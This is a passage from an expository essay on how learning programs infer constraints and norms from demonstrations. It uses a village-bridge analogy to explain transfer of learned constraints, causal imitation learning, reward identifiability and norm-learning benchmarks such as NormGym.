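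Qadri and colleagues also say that a constraint learned from a moderately agile car would make a clumsy one too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that whenever the moderately agile car can't avoid a crash, the clumsy one can't either. A clumsy car that drives safely would therefore never enter the forbidden states, so forbidding them rules out no safe way of driving. In the braking example, the car with weak brakes has to start braking 10 metres from the tree whether it must avoid the tree itself or the stronger car's tube. All these conclusions come from mathematical argument, since the researchers didn't test a constraint learned from one simulated car on another.

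If the villagers feared only for their own safety, the newcomer at the river is like the car with better brakes, because her constraint is still based on the old planks.

As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics and learning a constraint from each. The program would then forbid only the intersection of the tubes, meaning the states that every learned constraint forbids. If the villagers avoided the old bridge but used the new one, the intersection would leave the bridge open. If they avoided both, it would still forbid the bridge, as it should if they held an act norm. Researchers have shown something similar for rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards can transfer when demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics.

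Nobody has yet tested the proposal for constraints, and it has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends heavily on which vehicles the program observes. If one car needs 10 metres to stop and another needs 5, the intersection of their forbidden zones still includes the last 5 metres before the tree. Adding a hundred cars with worse brakes wouldn't shrink it. The program would need a car that can stop almost instantly, or cars with different weaknesses, such as one that brakes well but turns badly and another with the opposite problem.

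The other weakness is that one mistaken constraint is enough to permit a dangerous state, because a state remains forbidden only if every constraint forbids it. If each of five constraints has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a particular danger, the intersection misses it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The intersection also permits safe states that some, but not all, of the constraints mistakenly forbid. It is therefore better suited to cases where unnecessary caution is a bigger problem than an occasional accident.

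Qadri and colleagues also suggest describing constraints with features that don't depend on the vehicle. A constraint recorded as "distance from a tree" might be easier to reuse than one recorded as the car's exact position and heading. But someone has to choose those features, and choosing well requires already knowing a good deal about what the demonstrators were avoiding.

### Earlier reports of transfer

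Several researchers had already reported that learned constraints transfer well. Qadri and colleagues say that work in this field commonly used agile systems, which gave the impression that the algorithms recover the failure set.

Anwar and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to stay on one side of a line. They then transferred the learned constraint to a simple robot called Point and to an Ant with two disabled legs, and both performed about as well as experts. Two other methods also prevented violations, but their constraints ruled out so much that the robots earned less than robots trained without any constraint. The line was in the same place for every robot, as a speed limit is the same for every vehicle. For Point, the researchers also retrained the constraint using only the robot's position, because the other measurements were specific to Ant's body. This meant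 removing by hand some of the information that might have interfered with transfer.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) studied norms that people sometimes break in exceptional circumstances. They set a penalty of 50 for certain squares, colours and moves on a grid, and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Their program learned the penalties from 50 demonstrations and then moved to a new grid, where it learned faster and earned more reward than a program that started afresh. But both programs also received 50 demonstrations on the new grid, so the first could correct anything it had learned that no longer applied.

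*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) describes a program that infers an overall reward from demonstrations, without being given the exact reward, and splits it into one part for the task and another for the constraint. In one task, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. In new situations, the program's success rate was up to 72 per cent higher than the next best method's. *ILCL* (2025) compares a newer method with those of Anwar and Jang by transferring learned constraints to randomly generated environments.

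These experiments show that a program can reuse a constraint for a new body, object or layout, but not that it would detect when a constraint had become unnecessary. The tray, for example, had the same 15-degree limit with the new objects as with the old one.

### Penalties that a larger reward can outbid

What transfers also depends on how the program stores the constraint. It can prohibit certain actions or states, or it can subtract a penalty from the reward for them and look for the plan with the highest total reward. The second approach is easier to compute. Yue and colleagues asked whether it is as safe as a prohibition in a new environment.

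Yue and colleagues imagine two paths to a goal. One gives a reward of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other is safe and gives 1. An expert takes the safe path. To explain this choice, the program must put a penalty of more than 1 on the unsafe state, which they write as 1 + β, where β is any positive number. In the new environment, the reward is higher by β on the unsafe path and lower by β on the safe one. If β is 0.5, the totals are as follows.

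| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment, no penalty | 2 | 1 | Unsafe |
| Original environment, penalty of 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| New environment, penalty of 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Unsafe |

A program with a prohibition would take the safe path in both environments, because no reward can make up for entering the forbidden state. A prohibition thus resembles what Raz calls an exclusionary reason. The penalty can fail even if the reward for the unsafe path doesn't rise. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues, the reward for the unsafe path stays at 10 while the reward for the safe path falls. If it falls from 9 to 7, a penalty of 2 is enough at first but not afterwards, because the unsafe path is still worth 8 after the penalty.

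Yue and colleagues also work through a small grid in which a forbidden square lies on the direct route to a reward of 10. The discount factor, γ, is 0.7, so each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 30 per cent. At the last safe square on the direct route, going straight is worth 4.9 and going around about 2.4. A penalty of 3 reduces the value of going straight to 1.9, so the program goes around. In the new environment, the reward is 20 and some moves are less reliable. Going straight is now worth 6.8 even after the penalty, and going around about 4.0, so the program crosses the forbidden square. Even if every move remained reliable, the penalty would fail once the reward exceeded about 12.

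They then compared the two approaches on four simulated seven-by-seven grids. In the new environments, the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid. The program learned penalties faster than prohibitions, but only the prohibitions kept it out of forbidden squares in the new environments. With them, it still collected about as much reward as an expert. Penalties also failed to keep a simulated two-legged robot out of a forbidden area after its rewards rose by only 10 per cent and its observations became noisier.

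Prohibitions may require more data, because to learn one, the program has to estimate how much more reward each action would have brought than the expert's choice. Yue and colleagues calculate upper limits on the number of observations each approach needs, and the limit for prohibitions contains an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so it matters most for programs that give a lot of weight to the distant future. The limits also differ in other terms, and either approach may need fewer observations in practice.

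Soft constraints, which limit only the average cost, are less reliable than prohibitions. On one of the grids, a penalty remained safe when the reward rose from 1 to 1.4 but failed at 1.6, while the inferred soft constraint was still safe at 2. But a soft constraint can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose entering a certain square has a true cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 0.8. Because experts avoid the square, the program infers a cost of 0.85, which is high enough to explain their behaviour. In the new environment, attempts to enter the square succeed only 90 per cent of the time. The program calculates an average cost of 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, and allows the attempt, but the true average is 0.9, which is over the limit.

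### When the danger has gone

A prohibition that withstands changes is useful only while it is still needed. Yue and colleagues assume that it is. Their safety guarantee covers only actions that the true constraint rules out in both the old environment and the new one, and they assume at least one such action exists. Their guarantee that the program will also earn close to the highest possible reward rests on the stronger assumption that the true constraint is identical in both environments.

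If the villagers avoided the old bridge only because it was rotten, no restriction on the bridge would hold both before and after the rebuilding, so the guarantee of safety wouldn't cover it. If they held an act norm, crossing would be off limits both times, and the guarantee would apply. The newcomer would therefore need to know whether the restriction still holds to tell whether the guarantee is relevant to her.

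The experiments have the same limitation. Yue and colleagues changed the rewards and the reliability of the robots' movements or observations, but never made a forbidden area safe, so a robot was always right to stay out. Even if they had, counting violations wouldn't have revealed an outdated restriction, because a robot that needlessly avoids a safe bridge commits no violation. Researchers would have to remove the danger and check whether the robot earned less reward than an expert who knew it was gone.

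If the villagers avoided the bridge only for their own safety, three learners who behaved the same way at the old bridge could respond differently to a change.

| What the learner has stored | Carpenters replace the planks | The detour gets much longer, but the planks are still rotten |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for using the bridge | Takes the ford | Uses the bridge once the detour outweighs the penalty |
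| A prohibition on using the bridge | Takes the ford | Stays off the bridge |
| A prohibition on falling into the river, plus knowledge of the planks | Uses the bridge | Stays off the bridge |

Only the third learner responds correctly to both changes. The penalty eventually lets the first learner cross, but when it crosses depends on the length of the detour, not the state of the planks. If the villagers instead held an act norm, the third learner would break it as soon as the carpenters finished, and the second would be right to stay off. By the reasoning in Qadri and colleagues' lemma, watching people stay safe at the old bridge can't show a program whether to store the second or third kind of constraint.

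A program could also take into account that a constraint may stop applying. The program in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) predicts changes in the dynamics, the rewards, the safety costs and the validity of constraints, and adjusts its constraints to match. But it receives a safety cost after each action, which gives it direct information about the danger. A newcomer who always takes the ford gets no such information about the bridge, so she can't tell from her own experience whether the planks are rotten.

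## What changing the environment reveals

The newcomer can watch what other people do when the planks change, rather than test the planks herself. To interpret their response, she has to know what else changed at the same time and what they noticed. Researchers who study causation make such questions precise by drawing graphs with arrows from causes to effects.

### Safe days and a safe bridge

In the simplest graph of the river, the danger and the norm each have an arrow to the villagers' avoidance of the bridge. If nothing connected the danger with the norm, the newcomer could simply compare days when the old bridge happened to be safe with days when it wasn't.

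But suppose ten days in every hundred are feast days. Before each feast, the men prop up the old bridge so that a procession can cross, and the headman suspends the ban on using it until nightfall. On five of the other ninety days, the props are still in place because nobody has removed them, but the ban still applies. Villagers cross only when the props are in place and there is no ban. The graph now needs a third variable, the feast, with one arrow to the danger and another to the norm.

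If carpenters made the bridge safe every day, the villagers would still cross only on the ten feast days. A newcomer who doesn't know about the feasts finds that nobody crosses without the props, and that people cross on 10 of the 15 days when the bridge is safe. She may mistakenly conclude that danger explains most of the avoidance, and that people would use a permanently safe bridge about two days in three.

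The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference:

P(cross | safe) = 10/15 ≈ 0.67, but P(cross | do(safe)) = 10/100 = 0.10.

The "do" means that someone sets the variable from outside. The feast then no longer affects whether the bridge is safe, so we delete the arrow from the feast to the danger and keep the others. If we instead select the days when the bridge happened to be safe, we keep every arrow and get mostly feast days, when the norm doesn't apply either.

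A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so creates a misleading association between them. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. Such patients often do badly whatever the treatment, so the records can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

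If the newcomer learns which days are feasts, she can correct her estimate before the bridge is rebuilt. She works out how often people cross a safe bridge on feast days (always) and on ordinary days (never), then weights each rate by how common those days are, which gives 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.10. The correction depends entirely on the five ordinary days when the men forgot to remove the props. If they had always removed them, she would have no record from the old bridge of what people do when it is safe and the ban applies, and she would have to wait for the rebuilding.

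### The planks and what people believe about them

The graph still leaves out the villager's beliefs. Rotten planks keep her off the bridge only if she believes they are dangerous, so the arrow should run from the danger to her belief and then to her choice of route. Carpenters intervene on the danger, while someone who tells people about the repair intervenes on the belief, as the colostrum campaigns tried to do. If the carpenters replaced the planks secretly, everyone would keep wading even if there had never been a norm. If a liar announced that the rotten bridge was sound, those who had only been afraid would walk onto it. To find out whether fear was the reason, the newcomer needs to change what people believe, and the safest way is to repair the bridge and then show them the repair.

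Researchers may also be able to measure the belief separately. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method for people who operate a robot remotely and misunderstand how it responds to the controls. The program first uses a user's actions in tasks with known goals to infer what the user must believe about the robot's responses for those actions to make sense. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the user wants in tasks with unknown goals.

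At the river, the newcomer would need a task that no norm could affect. Suppose the carpenters used the same oak for a jetty. If villagers drive loaded carts along it, they presumably trust the timber and the workmanship, so fear of the planks probably isn't why they avoid the bridge. This inference relies on assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said every learner needs. The method assumes that people act almost optimally given their beliefs, and that those beliefs don't change. The second assumption is reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot for a while, but not for villagers in the weeks after a rebuilding, when they are still changing their minds.

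### When the demonstrator can see more

Someone who only wants to copy the villagers may still need to know their reasons, because they may be responding to things she can't see.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones filming a motorway from above. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that a driver watches on the car in front. In a toy version where every variable has two values, the driver always makes the right decision and scores 1. She accelerates half the time whatever else the drone sees, so a program that reproduces this frequency accelerates at random and scores 0.5, however much footage it learns from.

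Zhang and colleagues proved when copying can work for a learner who knows the causal graph but not how strong each influence is. If the learner sees everything the demonstrator responds to, copying is enough. Otherwise it needs a set of visible variables that accounts for every connection between the action and the outcome except the effect of the action itself. They call this the π-backdoor criterion, where π is the policy. No such set exists on the motorway, because the tail light, which the program can't see, affects both what the driver does and whether it turns out well. If the light affected only what she did, the program could match her score without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues add that a program can sometimes succeed by using the exact frequencies in the record, even when the graph alone gives no guarantee. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor,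 Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the criterion to series of decisions.

The newcomer's risk in ignoring the hidden cue depends on what the cue is. If a villager takes the ford whenever a friend is going that way, she loses nothing by ignoring the friend. If he takes it whenever he hears the planks creak, she could drown by copying how often he takes the ford instead of when he takes it.

Inferring a reward doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who responds to a car horn that the drone can't record, and who always does the right thing. In the footage, every combination of traffic and acceleration goes perfectly, which fits a reward that doesn't depend on what the driver does. All policies are equally good under that reward, and the one that ordinary inverse reinforcement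 learning picks scores 0.5 on the true reward, compared with the driver's 1.

Their alternative, causal inverse reinforcement learning, considers every model of the world that fits both the causal graph and the record. For each policy, the program finds the model in which that policy would fall furthest short of the demonstrator, and then it chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall:

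min over π of max over M of ( E[Y] − E[Y | do(π)] ),

where M is a model and Y is the reward. If the result is zero, the policy does at least as well as the demonstrator in every compatible world, and if it is negative, the policy does better. That is possible when the program knows something about the general form of the reward. In one example without hidden cues, a driver who accelerates at random scores 0.5, and a program that knows the form of the reward learns from her to score 1. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which this approach consistently outperformed the expert, while causally informed copying only matched it.

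The weakness of these methods is that someone has to supply the graph. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that it may not be available. The newcomer doesn't have it, because she is trying to find out whether it contains an arrow from a norm to the villagers' avoidance.

### Cues that work only in training

A learner can also go wrong by seeing too much. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a program that learns to drive from video in which a lamp on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict braking almost perfectly from the lamp, so it doesn't learn to look for pedestrians. When the program drives by itself, the lamp stays off until the program brakes, and it has learned no other reason to brake. A program that can't see the dashboard has to learn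 to look for pedestrians, and drives better. Similarly, a newcomer might notice that everyone who takes the ford carries a towel, and conclude that people without towels use the bridge.

This problem is still common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related failures, such as driving programs that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped. Each failure has so far needed its own remedy. There is a general remedy, but it involves repeatedly asking the demonstrator what to do while the program acts, which takes a lot of the demonstrator's time.

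Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, measured how much damage a misleading cue can do. They trained simulated robots to walk through mazes by imitating experts. Wind pushed a four-legged robot around and also disturbed its compass, so the compass reading correlated with the expert's turns without causing them. Tremors similarly disturbed a humanoid robot's vibration sensor. The researchers trained programs by each of four methods, with and without the misleading sensor, and then changed the wind or the tremors. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal under whichever method did best.

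| Maze | Expert | Best program without the sensor | Best program with the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6 | 90.7 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 24.7 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The differences are large for the four-legged robot. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the difference between the last two columns is too small to mean much.

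While the wind stayed as it had been for the expert, programs that used the compass did about as well as the others, and sometimes better. Tagor and colleagues conclude that nobody could have diagnosed the problem during training. The newcomer is in the same position if she tests her understanding of the villagers by predicting what they do at the old bridge. The researchers knew the causal graph and removed the compass from the programs' inputs themselves; the robots didn't discover that it was misleading.

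### Two bridges and one reward

If the newcomer doesn't have the graph, she can compare people who want the same things in different environments. Suppose a village upstream has the same customs and a slightly better bridge. An engineer tells her that the old bridge collapses with probability 0.1 and the upstream one with probability 0.05. The villagers know this too. The newcomer doesn't know how much they mind falling (h) or how large a penalty a norm adds (n).

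In the model from the earlier calculations, the natural logarithm of the number of ford trips per bridge crossing measures how much people prefer the ford. The bridge saves 2 units of effort, so the danger and the norm together must add up to 2 more than that preference. At the old bridge they total 10, as before, so 0.1h + n = 10. The upstream village provides a second equation.

| Ford trips per crossing upstream | What follows upstream | Harm of falling (h) | Norm's penalty (n) |
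|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 0.05h + n = 5 | 100 | 0 |
| About 245 | 0.05h + n = 7.5 | 50 | 5 |
| About 3,000 | 0.05h + n = 10 | 0 | 10 |

So she can tell a danger from a norm by comparing two unsafe bridges, and she can predict what the villagers would do on a safe bridge without seeing them near it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the general case, in which actions also affect later situations. They first showed how much a single environment leaves open. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, T the dynamics, γ the discount factor, and λ the amount of randomness in the demonstrator's choices. Let v(s) be the value that the demonstrator attaches to being in state s, including everything that may follow. Then the reward is

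f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Any choice of v gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. Even if the observer already knows the dynamics and how patient the demonstrator is, the behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics gives another formula for the same f. Setting the two formulas equal produces a system of equations for the unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, the reward is identifiable except for a constant added to every entry, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. If the equations have no solution, the two demonstrators can't share a reward.

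Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Each action in each state gives one equation, and each state has two unknowns, one value per demonstrator. The rank of the system is the number of equations left after removing those that the others already imply. For |S| states, the reward is identifiable exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, since nothing can determine the constant. In 100 randomly generated tests with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also differed enough when the only difference was that the walker moved at random 40 per cent of the time in one and 20 per cent in the other.

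If both bridges collapsed with probability 0.1, the upstream equation would repeat the first. If the upstream probability were 0.09, the equations would differ but be nearly useless in practice. To find h, the newcomer divides the difference between the two logarithms by the difference between the two probabilities. An error of 0.5 in the first difference changes her estimate of h by 10 when the upstream probability is 0.05, but by 50 when it is 0.09. She might then attribute half of a pure danger to a norm. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their general result, because observers always have to estimate behaviour from a limited sample.

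Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. This comparison could help with a danger like bitter manioc, whose effects take years to appear. An impatient cook cares less than a patient one about a goitre in ten years, but a neighbour's scolding tonight matters about equally to both. If both cooks prepare the roots with equal care, fear of slow poisoning is probably not the main reason.

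An observer can't learn some parts of a reward, no matter how many people they watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment containing something that changes by itself, such as the weather. Villagers can't influence the rain, so whether they generally like or dislike it needn't affect which route they take.

The newcomer can predict their route without knowing how they feel about rain. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from two environments is good enough to use in a third if watching a demonstrator in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states. After four experts had faced different winds, further experts revealed nothing more about the reward. The recovered reward was still not the true one, but a program trained on it behaved optimally in a new wind. In a model of a company's investments, the rank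 was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the researchers could still predict the company's behaviour in a much more volatile economy. When they also assumed that the reward depended on only three known quantities, they could identify it exactly.

These theorems cover rewards but, as Yue and colleagues point out, not constraints. They therefore apply to a norm that a large enough benefit can outweigh, but not directly to one that rules out the bridge whatever the benefit. Qadri and colleagues propose keeping only the prohibitions that every learned constraint shares. Their proposal relies on the same kind of variation between environments, but has no comparable rank condition.

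### What stays the same depends on what varied

A related approach is to look for a reward that stays the same across environments, because causes tend to be more stable than coincidences. A car that learned to drive in sunny California might associate blue sky with safety, which would fail elsewhere. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies this principle to inverse reinforcement learning.

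The principle can remove norms as well as coincidences. If the newcomer studied one village as its bridge decayed, was repaired and decayed again, the danger would vary while an act norm stayed constant. But if she studied fifty villages, each with its own customs and a rotten bridge, the wish not to drown would be constant and the norms would vary. A program that kept only what the villages had in common would learn to avoid rotten planks but would break local rules everywhere it went. The risk is particularly high for silly rules, because they can differ between places for no reason.

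Another recent method asks a language model what the demonstrator was trying to do. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot might learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant it to keep liquids away from things that water can damage. A robot that had learned the intended rule could carry an empty cup over the laptop, because there would be no liquid to spill.

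Their program gives the language model demonstrations and examples of behaviour that the person didn't prefer, such as the shortest path, and prompts it to infer the intention that explains the difference. When the robot later encounters an unfamiliar object, the model determines whether, given that intention, the object plays the same role as one from training. If so, the robot applies the reward it already learned. Otherwise it treats the object as irrelevant.

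Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the adapted reward picked the behaviour a person would prefer. It did 7 per cent better than the next best method when the robot had to place a mug or sweep up around a spill, and 20 per cent better when it had to pack a backpack or fill a drawer. The packing and storing tasks had more than one plausible purpose, so it makes sense that knowing the purpose helped more. Methods based on appearance or wording confused a paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush. A language model that wasn't given the intention also did worse, so the demonstrations added information beyond common sense.

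None of the four tasks involved an act norm, though. If the program watched villagers avoid the old bridge, both "stay off unsafe bridges" and "stay off this bridge" would explain why their route differed from the shortest one. The language model's choice between them would depend on its expectations about people, which may favour sensible purposes. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may describe an intention too broadly or too narrowly, and that their program doesn't yet hold back when it is unsure.

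### When the norm changes too

Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could replace several demonstrators with one whose environment changes over time, as long as the reward stays fixed and the demonstrator adapts. The carpenters' visit fits this description well, but the reward could change or the demonstrator could fail to adapt.

Rebuilding the bridge may also change the norm. The village might celebrate the new bridge with a ceremony that also ends its dedication to the drowned, or the headman might reserve the expensive oak for carts. The graph would then have an arrow from the rebuilding to the norm, and the carpenters would have changed both the bridge and the norm. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the rebuilding ended any act norm the village had. If the newcomer began with even odds that there was a norm and then sees someone cross, the probability that there used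 to be one falls only to about 0.23. It would have fallen almost to zero if norms never changed. She can still take the crossing as a sign that people may use this bridge now, but she shouldn't assume that they never had a norm, particularly if there is another old bridge nearby where nobody has held a ceremony.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, show that even complete data from before and after a change may not reveal what changed. Suppose a fair coin starts landing heads three times in four. Someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or all the tails into heads and half the original heads into tails. Both produce the same results. Ceriscioli and Mohan propose that a planning program keep a joint probability for what state the world is in and which change has occurred, and update it with each observation. The newcomer would then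 consider "they had no norm" and "they had one and gave it up" as separate explanations when someone crosses. The proposal is theoretical, and she would still have to list the possible changes in advance.

She can look for changes in the danger that give nobody a reason to reconsider the norm. In a dry summer, the river may be so low that a fall from the old bridge would do no harm, and everyone can see this without an announcement or a ceremony. She has to allow for low water also making the ford easier to wade. If the effort of using the ford drops from 3 units to 2, villagers who had feared only the fall should use the bridge about 73 per cent of the time, while those with the act norm should almost never use it. The dry summer is nearly as informative as the rebuilding, and less likely to change the norm.

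### When people are slow to notice

The demonstrator may also fail to adapt, because people who avoid a bridge have few chances to discover that it is safe. Suppose there is no norm, and each week one in ten of the villagers who still distrust the new planks learns that they are sound. The share of trips made by the bridge would be about 9 per cent after one week, 57 per cent after ten and 84 per cent after thirty. A newcomer who decided after the first week that the village had an act norm would be judging much too early.

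The rise in crossings rules out an act norm that everyone still holds, since that would keep crossings near zero. But a norm can also fade as people see respected neighbours break it without complaint, which would also make crossings more common week by week. To tell a fading norm from a changed belief about the danger, she needs to know when each villager learned about the planks. If people start crossing soon after they inspect the oak, their belief about the danger probably held them back. If they have known for months and cross only after the neighbours do, they were probably waiting to see whether anyone would object.

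## What sanctions and stated reasons add

Someone who steps on rotten planks may be injured, whereas someone who breaks a norm may be rebuked by neighbours, who can usually say why they object. A newcomer who hears a rebuke or a reason may therefore learn in a day whether people take a detour because of a hazard or a norm, which she couldn't learn from years of watching them take it. She still has to tell a rebuke from a warning, and a real reason from an invented one.

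### Learning norms without any rebukes

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, show how much agents can learn without being rebuked. Their simulated agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Each agent has a territory and one of three roles, such as cleaner or farmer.

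The learner considers 68 possible norms. A prohibition specifies an action and an effect, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation specifies a trigger, a result and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and usually follows them while pursuing their own reward. For each possible norm, it calculates how probable the others' latest actions would be if that norm were in force, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It becomes more confident that there is a norm against taking a neighbour's apples when it sees an agent walk around them, and less confident when it sees an agent take them.

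Suppose the newcomer at the river initially gives an act norm a probability of 5 per cent and wrongly believes that the old bridge is sound. With the effort figures used earlier, she would expect villagers without a norm to take the ford only 12 per cent of the time. Each detour she sees therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by about 8.4, and after three she is 97 per cent sure of it. If she had known about the rotten planks and how much the villagers feared them, she would have expected the detours anyway and stayed at 5 per cent. So this method can tell a danger from a norm only if the learner already knows about the danger.

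In the main experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. On average, it accepted 83 per cent of the real norms, meaning it became at least 95 per cent confident of them, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. These averages imply that it accepted roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When Oldenburg and Tan varied the number of real norms from one to five, the number of false ones stayed between about nine and twelve. Watching for longer increased the number of false norms, which was only one or two after 75 steps.

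Some false norms came from regularities in the environment. For example, the learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it didn't get that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A newcomer would make the same mistake if she concluded that villagers forbid walking on the ice, when the river never freezes. Other errors arose because the learner judged each norm as if it were the only one. It could accept two overlapping rules about dirt when one would have explained all its observations.

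The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this obligation was only 0.4.

In the farmers case, a cleaner who complained about not being paid would have shown that the obligation existed. A rebuke would not have helped in the dirty river case, because nobody had a chance to break the imaginary rule. These experiments included no sanctions, though Oldenburg and Tan note that sanctions could give learners both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply.

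They also put three learners together without any experienced agents. The learners watched each other, tried out the norms they thought might exist, and eventually agreed on some, many of which served no purpose. The researchers had given the agents a preference for complying with any norm they believed existed, so the result doesn't show that people would do the same. But it suggests how a group could acquire a norm without scolding anyone, if enough newcomers mistook a shared habit for a rule and then kept to it.

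### Fifty arbitrary norms and a red cross

Li and colleagues added sanctions in NormGym, their test of whether language models can learn a community's unwritten rules. A model controls a newcomer in a simple grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals in each episode, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The community has one hidden norm. If an agent breaks it, a red cross that everyone can see appears on that agent for one step.

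NormGym separates forbidden actions from impossible ones, which some methods for learning constraints treat alike. The newcomer can't move through walls, but it can always take an action that breaks the norm. If it does, it loses 20 points, as many as it gains from reaching both goals.

The 50 norms are all silly rules, and they come in four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding one of the doors.
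- Procedure norms restrict how or when they may act, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, which may have to zigzag away from the counter.
- Allocation norms govern shared resources, for example by requiring agents to fill the seats from left to right.

The model has 200 steps to learn the norm, during which at least one other agent breaks it. The model then keeps its final belief while it plays new episodes, in the same café and in a place it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm. "Joint success" means reaching both goals without ever breaking the norm.

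| Player | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new places | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its joint success from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. Most of its failures therefore came from not working out the norm, rather than from being unable to follow it. Four smaller models achieved joint success in at most 3.3 per cent of episodes in the café.

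Li and colleagues reported only the best human result for each norm, so the human figure doesn't describe a typical person. They recruited 50 people, and each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, which makes about four people per norm. They wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, not to measure average ability.

The models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents mustn't move within six squares of someone from another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without getting a red cross. Every violation in NormGym gets a cross immediately, so just one of these moves should have refuted the belief, but the model revised it only after it received a cross itself. The human participants mostly reported relying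 on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

Like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, the models inferred rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each model's final belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. For Claude Opus 5, 43 per cent of the rules were additions with no basis in the real norm, and another 29 per cent only repeated the task instructions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added areas where nobody may stand and a required exit route.

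Even so, the crosses can help a model tell a norm from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents a pointless habit, such as pausing after every move. No agent received a cross for not sharing the habit. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms, and it never took the habit to be the main rule. It did worse with the other two, which were about forbidden doors. In one of those cases, it interpreted the pauses as agents queueing and giving way to each other.

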